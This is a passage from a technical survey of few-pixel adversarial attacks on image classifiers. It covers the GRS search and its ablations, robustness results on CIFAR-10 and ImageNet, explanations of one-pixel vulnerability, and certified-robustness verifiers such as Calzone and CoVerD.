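A sticker or a smudge covers neighbouring pixels, while all the searches above may scatter their changes across the image. Heshmati and colleagues adapted the smooth count to encourage clusters. They slide a window across the image so that neighbouring windows overlap, and add up

$$\sum_b \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{i \in b} \delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right),$$

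where $b$ runs over the windows. When $\sigma$ is small, a window costs almost 1 if anything in it has changed and 0 otherwise, so changes that share windows are cheaper than scattered ones. The search starts with a large $\sigma$, which makes the problem smoother, and reduces it in stages.

In untargeted attacks on ResNet152 with ImageNet photographs, the search changed an average of 98 pixels when they could be anywhere and 666 when it favoured clusters. Another group-sparse method, GSE, changed fewer pixels (558), but they touched 1,392 windows, compared with 998 for the search, and GSE failed on 1.6% of photographs. Zhong and Liu also extended sparse-PGD to groups by using the mask to mark where to place a chosen pattern, such as a row, a small square or a star.

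Croce and colleagues' black-box search also worked better with scattered pixels than with a patch. With a single 20 by 20 patch (400 pixels), it made VGG misclassify 87.8% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly. With 50 scattered pixels, it succeeded on nearly all of them. Part of that difference comes from the search, because a white-box method succeeded on 98.3% with a patch of the same size.

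### Proposing with the gradient and checking the result

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, presents an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It is based on the observation that every search for a few pixels consists of a way to propose the next candidate and a rule for deciding whether to move to it.

| Search | Proposal | Moves to the candidate |
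|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Random pixels in random extreme colours | Only if the loss falls |
| Sparse-PGD | Gradient step on pixel scores and colours | Always |
| GreedyPixel | Next pixel in the ranking, best of eight changes | Only if the loss falls |
| GRS | Random pixels, with odds and colours set by the gradient | Only if the margin falls |

GRS is a fixed-budget, white-box attack, and it runs as follows.

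1. Repaint $k$ random pixels, then compute the margin and its gradient.
2. For each unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far repainting it would lower the margin. For each changed pixel, predict how much it is contributing now.
3. Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring large predicted gains, and the same number of changed pixels to restore, favouring small contributions.
4. Paint each added pixel in the extreme colour that the gradient recommends. A channel goes to 1 if raising it should lower the margin, and to 0 otherwise.
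5. Run the new image through the network. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap and use the new gradient. If it hasn't, undo the swap and set aside the pixels just tried until the search next accepts a swap.
6. Repeat for up to 10,000 steps, stopping at the first error.

At first GRS swaps 80% of the $k$ pixels at once, and by the end only one or two. Its design follows five rules based on measurements of how reliable the gradient is for each decision.

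The most important rule is to accept a swap only if it lowers the true margin. A misleading gradient may still waste steps, but it won't move the search to a worse image.

GRS follows the gradient's ranking only loosely when it adds pixels. It draws each pixel with odds proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. With $T = 4$, a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one, whereas with $T = 1$ it would be 55 times as likely. This caution is justified, because on two robust ImageNet networks the top 0.1% of pixels should each have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 according to the gradient, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. In a trial with $T = 1$ for added pixels, GRS left 13.0% and 11.0% of images unbroken on two networks, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% with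 $T = 4$.

When removing pixels, GRS follows the ranking more closely, with $T = 1$. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel, but 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.

GRS chooses each colour using only the sign of the gradient in each channel and does not adjust it further. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, the chosen colour was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, two to three times the 12.5% expected by chance.

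The last rule sets aside the pixels from a rejected swap. The gradient doesn't change until the search accepts a swap, so without this rule GRS would keep drawing the same few highly ranked pixels.

### Which parts of the search matter most

The next table gives robust accuracy when one part of the attack is removed at a time, so a higher number means a weaker attack. Most of these tests used GRS₀, a variant that removes pixels less selectively, sets no pixels aside and uses a quarter of its steps to adjust colours. It performs about as well as GRS on CIFAR-10.

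| Version of the search | Standard network, 5 pixels | L-infinity-trained network, 20 pixels | L2-trained network, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| GRS, accepting every swap | 17.5% | 26.1% | 24.4% |
| GRS₀ | 5.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| GRS₀, all pixels equally likely | 6.4% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| GRS₀, random extreme colours | 6.7% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| GRS₀, no gradient at all | 7.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% |

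Accepting every swap weakens the attack far more than ignoring the gradient does. On ImageNet, it left 9 to 24 percentage points more images unbroken. This result applies to a search that draws its swaps at random. Sparse-PGD takes directed steps, and accepting all of them weakens it less. On the L-infinity-trained network in the table, the projected version of sparse-PGD left 9.4% of images unbroken, compared with 26.1% for GRS without its acceptance rule.

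Setting pixels aside made little difference on most CIFAR-10 networks but was worth 1.1 to 2.0 points on the robust convolutional networks for ImageNet.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

A standard CIFAR-10 network has 21.8% robust accuracy when GRS₀ may change 3 pixels. When GRS may change 5 pixels, robust accuracy is 6.0%, and when it may change 10, which is 1% of the image, robust accuracy is 0.1%.

Other networks were adversarially trained against dense changes, which alter every pixel slightly. The usual training limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. The table shows how nine of these networks score when an attacker may change 20 pixels. The ordinary accuracies come from Zhong and Liu's tests, which did not include XCiT.

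| Network | Trained against | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, sparse-AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 87.4% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 84.6% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-28, modified loss | L-infinity | 92.2% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-28, extra generated images | L-infinity | 92.4% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | – | 8.9% | 8.5% |
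| PreAct ResNet-18 | L2 | 90.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| ResNet-18 | L2 | 89.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| WideResNet-28, extra generated images | L2 | 95.2% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| WideResNet-28, data augmentation | L2 | 91.8% | 13.7% | 11.8% |

Robustness to dense changes therefore gives almost no protection when an attacker may change 20 pixels, though it does help at smaller budgets. Under GRS₀ with 5 pixels, the L-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 kept 45.2% robust accuracy and the L2-trained ResNet-18 kept 59.6%, compared with 6.0% for the standard network. The first two figures fell to 22.5% and 32.1% with 10 pixels, and to 0.4% and 0.5% with 30. Dense training thus raises the number of pixels an attacker needs from a handful to a couple of dozen.

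This is unsurprising, because repainting even one pixel can be a much larger change than those these networks were trained on. Turning a black pixel white has an L2 size of 1.73, more than three times the training limit of 0.5, and an L-infinity size of 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. Networks trained against changes with a small L1 size, the sum of all the changes, did somewhat better. Their limit of 12 allows four pixels to change from black to white, and the two that Zhong and Liu tested kept about 17% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. Their ordinary accuracy was lower, at 76% and 81%.

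GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of the 18 main comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The exception was the L2-trained ResNet-18, where unprojected sparse-PGD alone beat GRS. In eight comparisons, GRS's advantage was too large to be chance. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of up to 30,000 forward passes per image, and the full sparse-AutoAttack ensemble uses up to 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, about a quarter of the time the ensemble's three searches took without early hand-offs between them.

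GRS still misses some vulnerable images. The robust accuracy of the L2-trained ResNet-18 falls to 3.9% if an image counts as broken when either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeds. Where a search gets stuck also depends partly on chance. On 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, two GRS₀ runs of 10,000 steps from different starting points broke more images than one run of 23,000 steps.

### Scores on ImageNet

A 50-pixel budget on ImageNet is comparable to a one-pixel budget on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy against GRS on 1,000 photographs. All the networks except the standard one were adversarially trained against L-infinity changes.

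| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust, fast training | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, robust | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

At 20 pixels, the two robust ResNet-50 networks score about the same as the standard one. Dense training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and a photograph that a network already misclassifies cannot count towards its robust accuracy, so these figures may hide some benefit from the training. The networks still misclassify about four in five photographs after the search.

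XCiT, a type of vision transformer, does much better. This fits Morshed and colleagues' suggestion that transformers dilute the effect of a single pixel, but the evidence is weak because XCiT is only one network and its training also differed from the others'. Its lead over the L-infinity-trained convolutional networks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, at 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

XCiT's measured robustness also depends on the search. At 100 pixels, the network still classified 34.0% of photographs correctly under Sparse-RS, a black-box search, but only 14.5% under GRS. A tester with only black-box access would therefore have measured more than twice as much robustness. At 50 pixels, combining GRS with sparse-AutoAttack lowers XCiT's score from 26.4% to 23.4%, so even the strongest single search overstates the network's robustness.

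## Why one pixel can change the answer

A CIFAR-10 network computes its scores from 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel change alters only three of them. The answer changes if this shifts the scores enough to overcome the margin between the top class and another class. In a convolutional network, the shift depends on the paths from the pixel to the output.

### How the change spreads through the layers

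In a 3 by 3 convolution that moves one step at a time, a pixel away from the edge lies inside nine windows. Changing that pixel can therefore alter a 3 by 3 square of values in the next grid. In the second layer, every window that overlaps this square may give a different result, so the affected square grows to 5 by 5. Each further layer adds one position on every side, so the square is $2n+1$ positions wide after $n$ layers. Changing a pixel at the centre of a CIFAR-10 image can affect the whole grid after 16 layers.

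The weights determine whether the change grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each route from the pixel to a later position multiplies the original change by the weights along it, and the total change at that position is the sum over all routes. The table shows how a change of 1 passes through layers in which all nine weights are equal.

| Layers | Square that can change | Routes to its centre | Change at centre, weights of 1/9 | Change at centre, weights of 1/2 |
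|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 9 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.07 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 361 | 0.06 | 22.6 |

Weights of 1/9 average the values under the window, so the change fades as it spreads, while weights of 1/2 amplify it. The change is much smaller at the corners of the square than at the centre because only one route leads to each corner. Real layers mix positive and negative weights, so some routes cancel, and a rectifier blocks a route wherever its input stays below zero.

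Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the same routes in reverse, asking which pixels influence one output value. They showed that the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equally weighted windows, each $k$ pixels wide, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

Twenty layers of 3 by 3 windows give a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, so most of the effect stays near the original position, although the square that can change is 41 pixels wide. Training changes this spread. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured trained ImageNet networks and found that the bell curve stopped widening with depth, with a standard deviation of about 60 pixels for both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

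Kim and colleagues also found that adjacent pixels can differ greatly in influence. Many networks shrink the grid by moving a window two steps at a time. With 3 by 3 windows, some pixels lie inside four windows, some inside two and some inside only one. Over several of these layers, the differences build up into a checkerboard of more and less influential pixels. Kim and colleagues suggested that a one-pixel search should focus on the more influential ones, but did not run one.

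### Propagation maps

Vargas and Su made the spread visible with propagation maps. They ran an image and its altered copy through the same network and compared the grids that each layer produced. If $F_{i,k}$ is the grid from filter $k$ in layer $i$, the map for that layer is

$$PM_i = \max_k \left| F_{i,k}(x) - F_{i,k}(x+\delta) \right|.$$

Each position in the map shows the largest change in any filter. A second map shows the average change across filters instead. The first version of the paper, from 2019, omits the absolute value from both formulas, which would hide filters whose values rose. Vargas and Su added the absolute value in the 2020 version.

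In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, one successful change began as a small spot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. Some differences were close to the largest value in the original grid. The change's strength rose and fell as it spread. The averaged map stayed at about the same level throughout, and the change was concentrated in a few filters.

Failed changes did not all fade. Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel to places where it no longer caused an error, and looked at three pictures:

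- On a cat, the change had almost disappeared by the last layer.
- On a horse, it spread at least as strongly as the successful change, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%.
- On an airplane, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

The airplane is the most informative case. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of its inputs. If $\Delta h$ is the change in those inputs, and $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the weights for the correct class and a wrong class, the gap between their scores changes by $(w_y - w_c) \cdot \Delta h$. Even a large $\Delta h$ leaves the gap unchanged if it is at right angles to $w_y - w_c$. To cause an error, a perturbation must reach the last layer and change its inputs in a direction that favors a wrong class, but a propagation map records only the size of the change.

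The averages are consistent with this. In 1,000 trials, 318 changes succeeded and 682 failed, and the average difference in each layer was very similar for both groups. The failed changes tended to be farther from the centre of the image. However, the two groups contain different pictures as well as different pixels, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

### Attacking the neighbours

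If vulnerability spreads through shared windows, a change that works at one pixel should often work at an adjacent one. Vargas and Su tested this with the same successful changes they had tried at random positions. For each one, they started from the original image and applied the change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, chosen at random.

| | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same change, adjacent pixel | 31.3% | 33.1% |
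| Same change, random pixel | 3.1% | 4.9% |

A pixel next to one that had changed the network's answer was about ten times as likely as a random pixel to change it too on ResNet, and seven times as likely on LeNet. Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable part of a network is a receptive field, the patch of pixels that feeds one of its internal values, rather than a single pixel. Two adjacent pixels share six of their nine windows in the first 3 by 3 convolutional layer, and after three such layers the 7 by 7 squares they can change overlap in 42 of 49 positions. In an exhaustive search on MNIST, Nam and Kil similarly found that about 95% of the vulnerable pixels had a vulnerable neighbour.

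The test probably exaggerates the role of shared windows, because a random pixel may lie in a corner of the picture, while a neighbour almost always lies on the same part of the same object. Comparing neighbours with more distant pixels on that object would separate the effect of shared windows from that of being on the same object. The exact position still matters, as about two-thirds of the neighbours also failed, because neighbouring pixels share windows but are multiplied by different weights inside them.

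### Where the vulnerable pixels lie

An ordinary one-pixel search is a poor way to map vulnerable pixels because its candidates crowd around the best solution. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, built a search called VrdAttack that keeps them apart. It uses differential evolution, but divides each candidate's fitness $F_i$ by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

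$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j \max(0,\; 1 - d_{ij}/r)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two candidates and $r$ is 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. The sum includes the candidate itself. If ten candidates with a fitness of 0.9 share one pixel, each scores only 0.09, so a lone candidate with a fitness of 0.3 ranks above them. In each generation, the search pools parents and children, keeps the better half by this adjusted score, and always retains the single most damaging candidate.

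Zhao and colleagues ran VrdAttack on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images per network, with 200 candidates and 100 generations. For comparison, they pooled ten runs of the ordinary one-pixel search.

| | ResNet18 | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 94.0% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Images with a vulnerable pixel | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Vulnerable pixels per such image, VrdAttack | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
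| Vulnerable pixels per such image, ten ordinary searches | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Vulnerable pixels in the background | 29.2% | 39.6% | 34.7% |

Both methods caused misclassification in about the same share of images, but VrdAttack found many more successful attacks on each one, in about a ninth of the time. The right colour change to a single pixel therefore works at roughly 4% of the positions in a vulnerable image. The true figure may be higher, because the search can return at most 200 pixels and may miss some.

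Zhao and colleagues used a segmentation program and human help to determine whether these pixels lay on the object or in the background. In 61% to 67% of vulnerable images, at least one vulnerable pixel lay in the background. Changing a background pixel lowered confidence in the correct class by 47 to 58 percentage points on average, compared with 55 to 74 for a pixel on the object. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on irrelevant detail. But the background shares in the table should be compared with the share of the picture that is background. If the background covers half of a typical picture, pixels on the object are more vulnerable than pixels off it.

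The location of the changed pixel also depended on the classes involved. Changes that switched the label between cat and dog mostly fell on the animal, while changes that switched it from ship to airplane often fell on the background. In a sample of 100 training images per class, 81% of the airplane pictures and 62% of the ship pictures contained sky. The networks may have learned to treat sky as evidence for "airplane".

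Medical images show a pattern similar to Vargas and Su's averages. In *Chromatic and Spatial Analysis of One-Pixel Attacks Against an Image Classifier*, Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier of breast-cancer tissue and found that successful changes lay near the centre of the image. The more effective ones also changed the pixel's colour more. A central position could matter because of what the picture shows there or because edge pixels lie inside fewer windows, and position alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

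Different networks have different vulnerable pixels. Zhao and colleagues compared three networks and found that the vulnerable pixels of any two overlapped by only 5.4% to 7.9%, and those of all three by 1.2%. A map of the vulnerable pixels in a picture therefore applies only to the network it was made for.

### Vulnerable pixels and saliency maps

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its influence on the network's output, usually using gradients. Zhao and colleagues compared their maps of vulnerable pixels with saliency maps from two common methods, Grad-CAM and Full-Grad, and found clear differences. They showed this on example pictures but did not measure the overlap.

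A mismatch is unsurprising, because gradients poorly predict the effect of repainting a whole pixel. Kim and colleagues point out that gradient-based maps also pick up the checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. A pixel can therefore contribute little to the original answer and still change it when repainted.

Vargas and Su proposed the conflicting-salience hypothesis, which holds that an adversarial change works by disturbing the saliency map, shifting influence from one part of the picture to another. Kotyan and Vargas (2021) examined this in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* by computing a CIFAR-10 ResNet's saliency maps for the correct and wrong classes before and after an attack. When the attack changed a few pixels strongly, the map for the wrong class moved towards or away from those pixels, while the map for the correct class hardly changed. A white-box attack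 that altered every pixel slightly instead blurred the map around the same region.

These observations fit the hypothesis but do not establish a cause. They come from selected pictures, without counts, and a map for a new answer will often look different because the answer is different. A stronger test would include perturbations of the same size that left the answer unchanged. If those shifted the map just as much, the shift could not explain the error.

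### Near boundaries and sensitive pixels

A one-pixel change alters only three input values, so its effect cannot come from many tiny input changes adding up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. The pixel still affects the output through many routes inside the network, and its contributions along those routes can add up, but only if the weights keep them from cancelling out.

Su and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that many images lie close to the decision boundary. Another possibility is that the network is unusually sensitive to a few pixels. Both matter, because a change of colour $v$ causes an error only if

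$$s\,\|v\|_2 > m, \qquad \|v\|_2 \le \sqrt{3},$$

where $m$ is the margin over some wrong class and $s$ is the average rate at which that margin falls as the colour changes. A small margin or a high sensitivity can satisfy the condition.

On Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 distance to a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.33. Changing one pixel can move an image by up to 1.73, five times as far, yet one-pixel searches fail on most clean images for most networks, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its L2 size.

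Suppose the decision boundary is flat and 0.33 from the image. If the shortest perturbation that reaches it were spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels, a perturbation confined to one pixel would have to be $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ times as long, or 10.6, but one pixel can change by at most 1.73. For a one-pixel change to reach the boundary, that pixel would have to account for at least about 3.6% of the squared length of the shortest perturbation, which is 37 times an equal share. Real boundaries curve, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that one-pixel errors need sensitivity concentrated on a few pixels even when the image is close to the boundary.

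The experiments support this combined explanation. The pixels that can change the answer make up a small part of each vulnerable image, and moving a successful change to a random position nearly always makes it fail. Su and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often on noisier pictures, on which networks tend to be less confident, as expected if those pictures lie nearer to a decision boundary.

Nearness also depends partly on the network. Based on the rates in the table, ResNet18 and VGG16 would both be vulnerable on about 17% of images if their vulnerabilities were unrelated, and Zhao and colleagues observed 16.5%. For ResNet18 and NiN, the expected rate is 9% and the observed rate is 14%. Some images may be difficult for several networks, but an image that is vulnerable in one network is often safe in another.

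### Why a few inputs can be enough

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) used geometry to argue that changing about $m$ inputs (a Hamming distance of about $m$) should be enough to make a network with $m$ classes produce any answer. The argument assumes that the network uses rectifiers, which make it piecewise linear, and that inputs can take any real value.

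1. Choose an image $x$ and any image $y$ that the network assigns to the target class. Move along the straight line from $x$ to $y$ and record the network's scores. This gives a path of scores that the network can actually produce.
2. Go back to $x$, choose $m$ inputs, and hold all the others fixed. Near $x$, a square matrix $M$ describes how the $m$ scores respond to these $m$ inputs.
3. If $M$ has an inverse, solve $M\delta = \Delta$ to find the input change $\delta$ that moves the scores by $\Delta$, the next small step along the path.
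4. When a rectifier switches on or off, compute the new matrix and continue until the scores match those of $y$.

The search may take thousands of steps, but it always changes the same $m$ inputs, so the Hamming distance never exceeds $m$. This argument fails for L2 distance because many small steps can add up to a large distance. One extra input helps the search when a rectifier switches and the new matrix gives a direction that leads straight back, so Shamir and colleagues predict $m+1$ changed inputs.

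Shamir and colleagues tested the prediction on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. Changing the same 11 pixels in different ways turned a 7 into every other digit, and the scores matched the target scores exactly. Their search found no solution with 10 pixels, and many runs with 11 never reached their target. They did not prove that the search must eventually succeed.

Unbounded inputs are the main weakness. Suppose two inputs affect the scores for "cat" and "dog" through

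$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Lowering "cat" by 1 and raising "dog" by 1 requires changing the inputs by −2 and +3. These changes solve the equations, but they are impossible in an image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that changing more inputs by smaller amounts could compensate.

The argument also covers reproducing a complete set of scores, which is harder than what a one-pixel search has to do. An untargeted search only has to raise one wrong class's score above the correct one's. In a linear network with unbounded inputs, changing any single input that has different weights for the two classes could do that. For a simpler classifier that divides the input space with $h$ flat boundaries, Shamir and colleagues show that changing one input is likely to be enough to reach any chosen region when there are more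 than $2^h$ inputs. Changing an input moves the point towards one side or the other of each boundary, and with enough inputs, one of them probably moves it towards the required side of every boundary.

Their theory explains why adversarial changes to only a few inputs should be common in principle, but not why changing one pixel works within the normal range of colours. It also predicts that adversarial training should not affect whether such examples exist, but within that range it does. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, two forms of adversarial training cut the share of vulnerable images on ResNet18 from 28.4% to 14.0% and 9.7%. Those networks may still make one-pixel errors at impossible colours, but an image classifier's vulnerability depends on which colours are allowed.

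### Resolution and architecture

One pixel matters less in a larger image. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found vulnerable pixels in 11.7% of images for AlexNet and 10.7% for ResNet50, compared with 28% to 60% on CIFAR-10. Each vulnerable ImageNet image had 20 to 30 known vulnerable pixels, about 0.05% of its area. Morshed and colleagues attribute the difference to each pixel carrying more of the image's meaning at low resolution.

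Experiments with patches instead of single pixels give some support to that explanation. When Zhao and colleagues allowed a 4 by 4 patch on ImageNet, with a separate colour for each pixel, the success rates rose to 40.0% for AlexNet and 28.0% for ResNet50. Such a patch covers about a third as much of the image as one pixel does in CIFAR-10. However, the test used only 100 photographs, and the search could choose 48 colour values instead of three.

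ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in more than resolution. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, and the networks and training images are different. The search also made only about 1.6 queries per pixel position on ImageNet, compared with 20 on CIFAR-10, so it probably missed more successful one-pixel changes on ImageNet. An experiment could isolate the effect of resolution by training the same kind of network on the same photographs at several sizes and searching each size equally thoroughly.

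Comparisons between architectures have a similar problem. VGG16 looks twice as vulnerable as ResNet18 in Zhao and colleagues' results, but it was also less accurate, so its margins may have been smaller. On clean images, Su and colleagues' attack success rate for their own VGG16 was about half of Zhao and colleagues' rate, while the two groups' rates for NiN were close. Differences in training and search settings can therefore matter as much as the architecture.

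Skip connections, which carry values past some of the layers in a ResNet, plausibly help it resist these attacks. Luo and colleagues calculated that skip connections narrow the area that influences each output, and Morshed and colleagues credit them with partial resilience. Testing this would require comparing two networks of similar accuracy that differ only in their skip connections. The layer-by-layer widening described above does not apply to vision transformers, which can mix information from distant patches as early as the first layer.

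## Proving that no few-pixel change works

When a search fails on an image, a verifier can determine whether any change within the pixel budget causes an error. If a search finds a six-pixel change that causes an error, and a verifier proves that no change of five or fewer pixels does, then the smallest change that causes an error on that image is six pixels.

Exhaustive search can prove that no one-pixel change works on an MNIST image, but it cannot go much further. A 28 by 28 image has 80 million sets of three pixels, about 2.4 trillion sets of five and 316 trillion sets of six. Each set of five pixels also has about 1.1 trillion combinations of grey values. A verifier that handled all the values of a set in one step and checked a thousand sets a second would still take 77 years to check the sets of five. A practical verifier therefore has to cover many values and many sets of pixels at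 once.

### Linear bounds on the margin

To deal with many colours at once, a verifier replaces the margin with a simpler function that never exceeds it. Rectifiers are the main obstacle, because everything else in a typical small network is a weighted sum. Suppose that the input $z$ of a rectifier must lie between −1 and 3. Its output, $\max(0, z)$, is then never below the line $z$ and never above the line $0.75(z+1)$. The verifier puts two such lines in place of each rectifier and works backwards through the layers until it has a linear function $g$ of the pixel values that satisfies

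$$g(x') \le \text{margin}(x')$$

for every permitted image $x'$. If the lowest value of $g$ is above zero, the network is right on all of those images. If it is below zero, nothing follows, because the true margin may be higher. Unlike an estimate from the gradient, this bound is guaranteed for every permitted change, however large.

The lowest value of $g$ is easy to find, even with trillions of possible pixel sets. In a linear function, the effect of changing one pixel doesn't depend on the others. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of channel $j$ of pixel $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be its value on the 0-to-1 scale. The most that pixel $i$ can lower $g$ is

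$$c_i = \sum_j \max\big(w_{ij}\,x_{ij},\; -w_{ij}(1 - x_{ij})\big),$$

which means setting each channel to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if it is negative. The worst change to $k$ pixels therefore lowers $g$ by the sum of the $k$ largest values of $c_i$.

Suppose that $g$ is 1.5 on an image of four grey pixels.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Most damaging value | Largest drop in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
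| A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The worst two-pixel change alters B and C and lowers $g$ to 0.1, so the network is robust to any two-pixel change. With three pixels, $g$ can fall to −0.2, and the bound does not establish whether the network is robust. Pixel A has the largest weight but is already almost black, so changing it can lower $g$ only slightly.

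On its own, this bound is usually too loose to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, tested it on eight small networks with a budget of one pixel. On an MNIST network with fully connected layers, in which every value depends on every value in the layer before, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images. Four convolutional MNIST networks each had 93 to 95 robust images, and the bound proved robustness for 0 to 57 of them. It proved robustness for no images from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10.

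The bound is loose because the two lines that bound each rectifier's output leave a gap, and the gaps add up over the layers. The gaps shrink when fewer pixels can change, because each rectifier's input then has a narrower range. Verifiers therefore split the problem into parts in which most pixels stay fixed.

### Covering designs

Suppose a verifier fixes all but 50 pixels of an image and proves that no change to those 50 alters the network's classification. This also proves that no change to any five of them does, so one proof covers all 2.1 million sets of five. The remaining task is to choose groups of pixels, called blocks, so that every set of five pixels in the image lies inside at least one block. Such a collection of blocks is called a covering design.

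Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, give a small example with pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 and a budget of two. These four pixels form six pairs, and three blocks cover them all:

- {1, 3, 7} contains the pairs 1–3, 1–7 and 3–7.
- {1, 3, 8} contains 1–3, 1–8 and 3–8.
- {3, 7, 8} contains 3–7, 3–8 and 7–8.

Three checks replace six, although three of the pairs are covered twice. The saving grows quickly with the size of the blocks. The table gives the minimum number of blocks, calculated by dividing the number of five-pixel sets in an MNIST image by the number in each block. Real coverings need more because their blocks overlap.

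| Pixels per block | Sets of five in a block | Blocks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 trillion |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,369 |

Large blocks are harder to prove, however, because more pixels can change.

### Calzone

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023), presented at the SPLASH conference, introduced Calzone, the first verifier built on this idea. Earlier verifiers could check only one set of pixels at a time.

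1. Try to prove sample blocks of many sizes, and record how often each size succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Use these figures to choose the block sizes with the lowest expected total time.
3. Cover the image with blocks, and check each one with an existing verifier that lets every pixel in the block take any value.
4. If a block fails, cover it with smaller blocks and check those.
5. If a block fails when it is already as small as the budget, pass it to a mixed-integer solver. The solver treats each rectifier exactly, as either on or off, and either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

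Block size matters because each failure adds a lot of work. Replacing one failed block of 50 pixels takes at least 137 blocks of 20. If a tenth of the large blocks fail, the follow-up work is about 14 times the original work, though the total is still far less than starting with blocks of 20 would take.

Calzone is sound, meaning it never certifies an image that a permitted change can cause the network to misclassify. It is also complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. It usually finished within minutes, but took a few hours on the hardest cases, which included budgets of five pixels. A mixed-integer solver given the whole problem directly failed to scale even to three pixels.

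Calzone's results provide a check on the one-pixel searches. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 70 of 100 images correctly and that Calzone proved 61 of them robust to any one-pixel change. Changing one pixel can therefore alter the network's answer on at most nine of the 70, or 13%. Zhao and colleagues' search gave similar rates for two other adversarially trained networks, so there is no sign that one-pixel searches miss a large share of vulnerable images.

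### Better coverings and tighter bounds

Calzone gives all the blocks in a covering the same size, which makes its coverings larger than they need to be. The smallest coverings come from finite geometry, whose lines and planes overlap very little, but these exist only for certain numbers of points. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a tool that lets block sizes vary. It takes a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, assigns the pixels to some of the points at random, and deletes the remaining points.

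For example, seven points can form seven lines of three points each, with every pair of points on exactly one line. For an image of five pixels, delete two of the points. Two lines then keep three pixels, four keep two, and one keeps a single pixel, which needs no check because it contains no pair. Every pair of the remaining pixels still lies on exactly one line, and the verifier can check lines of different lengths.

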